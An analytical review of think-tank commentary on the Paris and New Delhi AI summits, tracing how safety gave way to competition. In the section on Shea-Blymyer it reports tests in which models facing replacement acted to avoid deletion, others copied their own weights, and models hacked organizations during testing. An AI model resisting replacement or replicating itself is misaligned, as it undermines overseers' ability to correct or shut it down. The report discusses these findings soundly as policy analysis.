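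Caroli summarized Vance's speech mainly as a message to Europe. She left out the opening line about safety, the argument about dominant companies and the final qualification, which made him sound milder in one respect and cruder in others. She also quoted him on regimes that "weaponize AI for censorship, surveillance and propaganda". Those words are not in Roll Call's transcript, although he made all three accusations.

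### Competition as the thing that displaced cooperation

Caroli saw the "major power plays" at the summit as a sign that AI had become "a source of geopolitical competition instead of a reason for international cooperation". This reverses the distraction reading, because Caroli thought competition had drawn governments away from cooperating on risk.

The competitors in Caroli's article are mostly allies. Macron presented France as Europe's AI leader and boasted of its nuclear power with "plug, baby, plug", making fun of Trump's promise to drill for oil. Vance spoke before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and did not stay to hear her say that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". Caroli found the friction slightly odd because von der Leyen's message was as optimistic as Vance's.

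Caroli called China America's main rival in AI, but noted that it had signed the statement. She wrote that "at least some appear to be listening" to the warnings about safety, and her leading example was China's announcement of a new body in response to calls for a Chinese safety institute. She added that this body works differently from the British and American institutes.

Other observers saw the same change. Scott wrote that competition had become the "North Star" for lawmakers, meaning mainly economic growth, but also the dispute between Washington and Brussels over regulation. *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a briefing by the consultancy DGA Group, reported "more competition than coordination" and, like Caroli, that safety had been "relegated to side events".

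It is harder to establish whether competition caused the change. Officials told CSIS in May 2024, before the American election, that safety would be only one of five topics in France, so Vance cannot have been the reason the French gave it less prominence. France's wish to catch up in AI is a likelier cause. That is also competition, but it is commercial and has little to do with containing China.

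Caroli and Vance agree on more than their tone suggests. Both assumed that leaders have limited attention, and that concentrating on opportunity leaves less of it for risk. Vance thought this was the right choice, while Caroli objected that the risks had grown too much. Their disagreement depends on how large the risks are, which neither estimated. Caroli also did not answer Vance's point about what would be lost through delay.

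Gregory Allen defended safety work as part of competing with China, an argument that Vance's supporters might find harder to dismiss. He told Shivaram that there was "some reason" to worry about overregulation, but that "completely throwing out the baby with the bathwater on AI safety and security issues" could give China a chance to lead on the subject. Unlike Caroli, who regretted the turn toward competition, Allen accepted it and thought his own side was about to lose part of the contest.

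His argument for safety depends on the possibility that a rival might get credit for it, so it would no longer hold if China stopped caring about safety. The phrase "safety and security issues" is also broad enough to cover everything from stolen models to bioweapons, so it is unclear whether he was thinking of control at all.

Allen said more on 14 February in the CSIS podcast episode *Unpacking the AI Action Summit* (2025). The episode notes list only topics and starting times. He spent about seven minutes on France's goals, five on Vance's speech and two and a half on why the United States and Britain had refused to sign. The last listed topic, the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute, began nine and a half minutes before the end, so he may have discussed it the longest. The notes don't include his opinion of the renaming or show whether he mentioned the side events on control. Judging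 by the NPR interview, he and Caroli both thought abandoning safety would be a mistake, for different reasons.

### A harsher verdict from Britain

Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed with Caroli that the safety discussion had moved to the side events, but he was much angrier about it. In RUSI's commentary he wrote that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organizations had hurriedly arranged sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, and discussion of Bengio's report took place in a back room. He noticed that current harms also got little attention, which is evidence against the idea that the summit had merely shifted its focus from distant risks to present ones.

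Ó hÉigeartaigh also went further than Caroli, who thought that rivalry had displaced cooperation, and argued that rivalry could itself bring about the disaster. In his view, the most direct route to losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) is a race in which the leading countries neglect safety to stay ahead. On this view, Vance's advice to concentrate on winning could make loss of control more likely, and competition makes it urgent to worry about control.

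He advised against steering the next summit, in India, back to Bletchley's goals because he thought combining extreme risks with inclusion, growth and social harms would confuse all of these issues and lead to weak agreements. He preferred separate talks on safety and security, limited to the most advanced models and closely involving technical experts. He thought the Trump administration would find such talks less threatening than broad regulation.

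That hope is in some tension with his own report that Washington had wanted existential risk kept out of the Paris statement. He may have expected "security" to be a more acceptable word. He suggested that cooperation with China start with misuse as well, specifically criminals and other non-state actors using powerful models to attack infrastructure or commit fraud. Governments could cooperate on that for years without making progress on control.

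Ó hÉigeartaigh added that a major international incident involving a powerful model might change what seemed possible. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was roughly this kind of incident.

### New Delhi, and the officials who wanted no more summits

Caroli reported that Paris had produced so few tangible results that some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for no more summits. They preferred to focus on existing commitments, including the UN's Global Digital Compact and the Global Partnership on AI.

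The next summit went ahead anyway, in New Delhi in February 2026. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that delegates from over 100 countries attended, along with more than 20 heads of state and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Caroli's report could still be accurate, since she claimed only that some officials were thinking about making the request.

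The declaration also had more support than the one in Paris. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit raises India's profile in global AI landscape* (2026) counted 89 signatories, including the United States and China, and noted that the text omitted "inclusivity". This fits Caroli's explanation of why the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which had used such language. But it is only one case, and by 2026 the administration no longer had an unfinished action plan as an excuse for not signing.

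Safety was still not the main focus at the New Delhi summit. Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the summits had moved from existential risk at Bletchley to the "real-world impact" of AI in New Delhi. India divided the work among seven groups, and the one on "trusted AI" had the name closest to safety. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described a similar shift toward spreading and adopting the technology, and DGA Group noted that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" had been renamed.

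CSIS's coverage was mostly about development as well. Its web page *India's AI Impact Summit*, which collects the center's work before the meeting, has ten entries, and none of their titles mentions control or AI safety. The only title containing "catastrophe" belongs to an article about privacy in disaster management. The Wadhwani Foundation's *Exploring Global AI Policy Priorities* describes a conference CSIS held on 30 January, which covered governance and may have included safety.

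Allen recorded a podcast episode in New Delhi on the summit's last day. The notes in CSIS's feed list the event's highlights, India's goals, new investments, and speeches by chief executives and officials. Ten days earlier, he had released an interview with two contributors to the second *International AI Safety Report*, one of whom wrote its section on technical safeguards. The interview ran 94 minutes and the summit episode 51, so Allen gave safety more time than the summit, but in a separate episode. Someone who listened only to the summit episode could therefore underestimate CSIS's interest in safety.

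In April, the month Allen announced he was leaving, CSIS held a half-hour discussion of the results. The event announcement, CSIS's *Outcomes from the India AI Summit* (2026), described the meeting as "moving beyond questions of safety and governance" toward implementation and development. It does not mention Caroli's complaint that leaders had changed the subject while the risks were growing. But the event was part of a conference on development, and the speakers were Rick Rossow of CSIS and an adviser from the World Bank, so the audience would not have expected to hear about runaway AI.

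## CSET on Paris: an attendee's account of risk pushed aside

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, attended the Paris summit and described what he saw in an *Expert Q&A* with Tom Nagorski, managing editor of The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. The publication edited the interview for length and clarity, so its exact wording may not be reliable. Shea-Blymyer used the first person throughout and did not claim to speak for CSET.

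### What he saw

Nagorski began by asking whether the summit had been a contest between worry about AI's safety and excitement about its opportunities. Shea-Blymyer thought that was "largely correct". He had found mostly an industry focus at the main summit, on what AI can do for people, while "quite a few official side events" he attended were more about the risks. He took this split between the main summit and its side events as the result of the contest.

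The interview's introduction quotes his remark that risks were "sort of pushed off to the side". In his answer, the phrase is close to a pun on "side events". It describes where the sessions took place and gives little indication of how seriously anyone took them.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had complained that the summit cut out discussion of risk. The events Shea-Blymyer attended were on the official program, though as a minor part of it. Both men could be right about what they saw, but Shea-Blymyer's account suggests that the organizers demoted discussion of risk without removing it.

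When asked what concrete steps the summit had taken on governance, he said that a lot of those happen behind closed doors, and that as an academic he could speak only about ideas governments might adopt. He said one of these, a system for reporting incidents in which AI causes harm or nearly does, had "seen some pickup at the event", but he did not say who had picked it up. CSET had an interest in the idea because it had just published a report by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase on what a mandatory reporting system would need.

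Almost everything else in the interview is judgment.

### Loss of control, by name

Late in the conversation, Nagorski asked what people were not worried enough about. Shea-Blymyer started with deepfakes, which already cause harm. "On the more extreme ends", he cited work by Apollo Research and Palisade Research, two groups that test AI models for dangerous behavior. They had reported that systems told they might be replaced acted in ways that seemed meant to prevent their deletion. He also mentioned a recent Chinese report suggesting that some systems could copy the core of their own model onto another machine. "This is a real concern, this threat of replication and loss of control," he said.

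No other analyst at either center is known to have said this so directly when discussing one of the three summits. Laura Caroli of CSIS had mentioned loss of control only as a subject other people discussed, while Shea-Blymyer raised it as his own worry, without prompting from Nagorski. His examples hardly fit misuse, since no criminal is involved when a model resists deletion.

In July 2023, participants in CSET's roundtable with Google DeepMind listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that developers were starting to test for. By February 2025, Shea-Blymyer could point to researchers who said they had found some autonomous replication.

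Tests like these show what a system can do when researchers tell it that it may be replaced, not how it behaves in ordinary use. Shea-Blymyer did not say how often the systems resisted or what other instructions they had. Copying a model is also only part of what the 2023 roundtable meant by replication, since a copy that nobody runs does no harm.

He seems to have recognized the gap. Summing up, he contrasted "evidence right now of misuse" with "fears" about systems that people do not understand well enough to control. He placed other problems between the two. Many language models work badly in languages that are rare on the internet, for instance, and he had heard Nobel laureates in economics predict greater pay inequality. Loss of control was one item in a long answer, and he did not put it first.

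He also asked for nothing that only the risk of losing control would justify. Besides incident reporting, he wanted developers to be more open about how they test their systems. He called this one of his "hobby horses" because the tests and disclosures of the time made it hard to tell whether one system was safer than another. Better disclosure would help with loss of control, but also with bioweapons and faulty hiring software. The 2023 roundtable came closer to a specific request when it suggested compulsory tests.

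### Speed, regulation and China

Nagorski made some of the interview's boldest claims. He told Shea-Blymyer that the United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement "basically" because of the attitude in Vance's speech, which does not fit Britain's own explanation. Shea-Blymyer's reply opens with "I agree", but he went on to address the other half of the question, how safety and innovation could coexist, so it would be wrong to credit him with Nagorski's theory of the refusals.

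Nagorski had also mentioned a report that "red lines" for AI were a big focus in Seoul. Shea-Blymyer could have discussed the thresholds for severe risk that ministers there had hoped to define, or their concern about models evading oversight, but talked about Vance instead.

His complaint about Vance was practical. He said governments were worried about AI's risks and understood that dealing with them takes international coordination, but he asked what incentive they had when an American vice president told them it was unnecessary. That exaggerates what Vance said, since Vance had not dismissed every concern about safety, but the point about incentives still holds. A government considering costly safety rules will want to know whether the country with most of the leading AI companies will share the cost.

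On speed, he was disappointed that nobody was discussing how to have safety and innovation at the same time. He argued that the two are connected, because a safety technique had become a way to make models more capable. Developers had used reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach chatbots not to explain how to build bombs. More recently, they had used reinforcement learning to make models better at thinking in steps, as with OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the R1 model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

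The history is a little too simple, since reinforcement learning is decades older than chatbots and researchers had long used it to make machines better at games and other tasks. He also did not address an uncomfortable implication of the argument. The 2023 roundtable listed long-term planning as a dangerous capability, so if methods for making AI obedient also make it a better planner, safety research can add to the problem it is meant to solve.

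His comparison with aviation is simpler and stronger. People would not board planes they thought unsafe, and engineers understand how to build safe planes far better than anyone understands how to build safe AI. Even a government that cares only about growth therefore has some reason to care about safety.

Nagorski then asked how far DeepSeek, and China generally, encouraged people to "forget the guardrails". Shea-Blymyer called this a core part of diplomatic strategy and thought an "us-versus-them" outlook was driving the race. He warned against being "blindsided by the risks". Like Caroli, he thought rivalry was drawing attention away from risk, which is nearly the opposite of the distraction reading. But he did not go as far as Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued that a race could itself cause a loss of control. He also did not answer the hawks' main question of what the United States should do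 if caution would let China catch up.

His most original point was about American politics. He began his career in AI policy in 2019, with President Trump's first executive order on AI, which he said called for regulation and technical standards and addressed both competition and safety. Six years later, he said, the focus on safety had gone. He blamed this partly on growing competition and partly on "the politicization of the concept of AI safety". If he is right, officials in Washington might avoid the word "safety" because it seems to align them with one political side, whatever they believe about AI.

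This may explain Vance's tone, but it explains the French agenda less well. Shea-Blymyer said that six months earlier he would have expected harms and risks to remain a big part of the conversation. Yet CSIS had heard in May 2024 that France would focus less on safety. GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez faire* traces France's turn toward business to late 2023, when its government tried to weaken the EU's AI Act to help firms such as Mistral.

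Asked about the next summit, he declined to predict its focus but thought "a plane crash of AI systems" might change the political discussion. Nothing on that scale has happened. But The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models hacked into three organizations during testing. That disclosure came days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The article adds that by September new industry warnings had revived the argument over whether AI could escape human control. It also cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which predates both disclosures and found early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would make loss of control possible.

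### "Safety Is Out" in the newsletter

CSET's newsletter, *policy.ai*, covered the Paris summit in its issue of 20 February 2025. The issue opened with DeepSeek, because its models had just sent Nvidia's share price down by about 17% in a day, followed by two new OpenAI products. The summit was the first item in the government news and ran to about 330 words, much longer than the item on Bletchley.

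The newsletter item is headed "At Paris AI Summit, Safety Is Out and Competition Is In", but the word "safety" does not appear in it again. Its only explanation of the safety focus that had been dropped is a clause about how the organizers of the British and South Korean summits had framed them around managing AI risks, without specifying the risks. The rest covers Vance's call for lighter regulation, his departure before Ursula von der Leyen spoke, Macron's investment package, and promises from Macron and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, to simplify the rules. The item does not mention the side events, although a colleague had spent much of his time at them.

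The competition in the heading is mostly for investment. The newsletter considered it most notable that several countries, above all the United States and France, used the summit to publicly promote themselves as leading places to develop AI. The item does not mention China, which had signed the Paris statement, although the editors had emphasized China's role at Bletchley in 2023. A writer who thought safety talks gave Beijing an advantage would very likely have mentioned China. The heading describes a change of fashion in neutral terms.

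Neither newsletter named loss of control, and the later one described the danger more vaguely. The 2023 newsletter at least reported that governments saw a danger in frontier models. But the later omission means less, because the Paris statement also left out loss of control.

The bigger difference is in what each issue pointed readers to. The 2023 issue linked to the roundtable report, with its list of dangerous capabilities. The 2025 issue lists two pieces on the summit that CSET staff wrote or contributed to, both mainly about governance and regulation. It does not list Shea-Blymyer's interview, perhaps because of timing. Subscribers were therefore less likely to read about loss of control than in 2023, even though someone at CSET had now spoken about it more plainly.

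The same issue followed US safety policy more closely. President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of particularly powerful models to share details of their training and the results of adversarial testing. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist had wanted much the same information for their registry of frontier models. The newsletter also passed on reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology expected to dismiss 497 people, and that the American AI Safety Institute, which it housed, could face cuts. This was probably worse news than anything in the Paris statement for anyone who wanted models tested for signs that they evade oversight.

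### Hoffmann, Toner and the summit after Paris

Before the summit, Mia Hoffmann, CSET's specialist on the EU, wrote an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with her colleagues Mina Narayanan and Owen Daniels. In the title, they asked whether Paris would produce a unified approach to governing AI or "just be another conference". The short notice in CSET's *Will the Paris artificial intelligence summit set a unified approach to AI* (2025) gives the meeting's aim as a shared and effective framework for governance. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) reported similar doubts on the opening day, with growing concern that little concrete action would follow.

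Afterwards, Hoffmann told GZERO Media that the new European Commission seemed to have abandoned its predecessor's focus on oversight. She said its leaders were "buying into the regulation vs. innovation narrative" that dominates American debates. Her comment resembles Shea-Blymyer's disappointment that people treat safety and innovation as alternatives. But Hoffmann was talking about regulation in general, and her quoted remarks do not address control.

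By September 2025 Toner was CSET's interim executive director. That month she recorded an interview of well over two hours with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and has long been interested in AI risk. She described CSET's work as its head but gave her opinions on AI as her own. The conversation turned to loss of control several times but never to the summits. The closest it came was a question about why the United States and China were not negotiating over artificial general intelligence. Toner said the groundwork was missing, because governments hardly agreed on whether anyone could build such a system, how soon, or whether it would be good or bad.

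Her answer describes a difficulty that the summits' hosts also faced, though she was not judging the summits. The ministers in Seoul could agree on a sentence about AI evading human oversight without agreeing on how likely that was. China, the other party to the talks she had in mind, had not agreed even to the sentence.

No CSET comment on the New Delhi summit of February 2026 is known, though one may well exist. The summit was relevant to Shea-Blymyer's question about what incentive other governments had to coordinate. Brookings took the American endorsement of the Delhi declaration as a sign that Washington might support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance of AI. But the American message there was mainly about exporting chips, cloud services and models, which gives other governments a reason to deal with Washington but not particularly to work on keeping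 AI under control.
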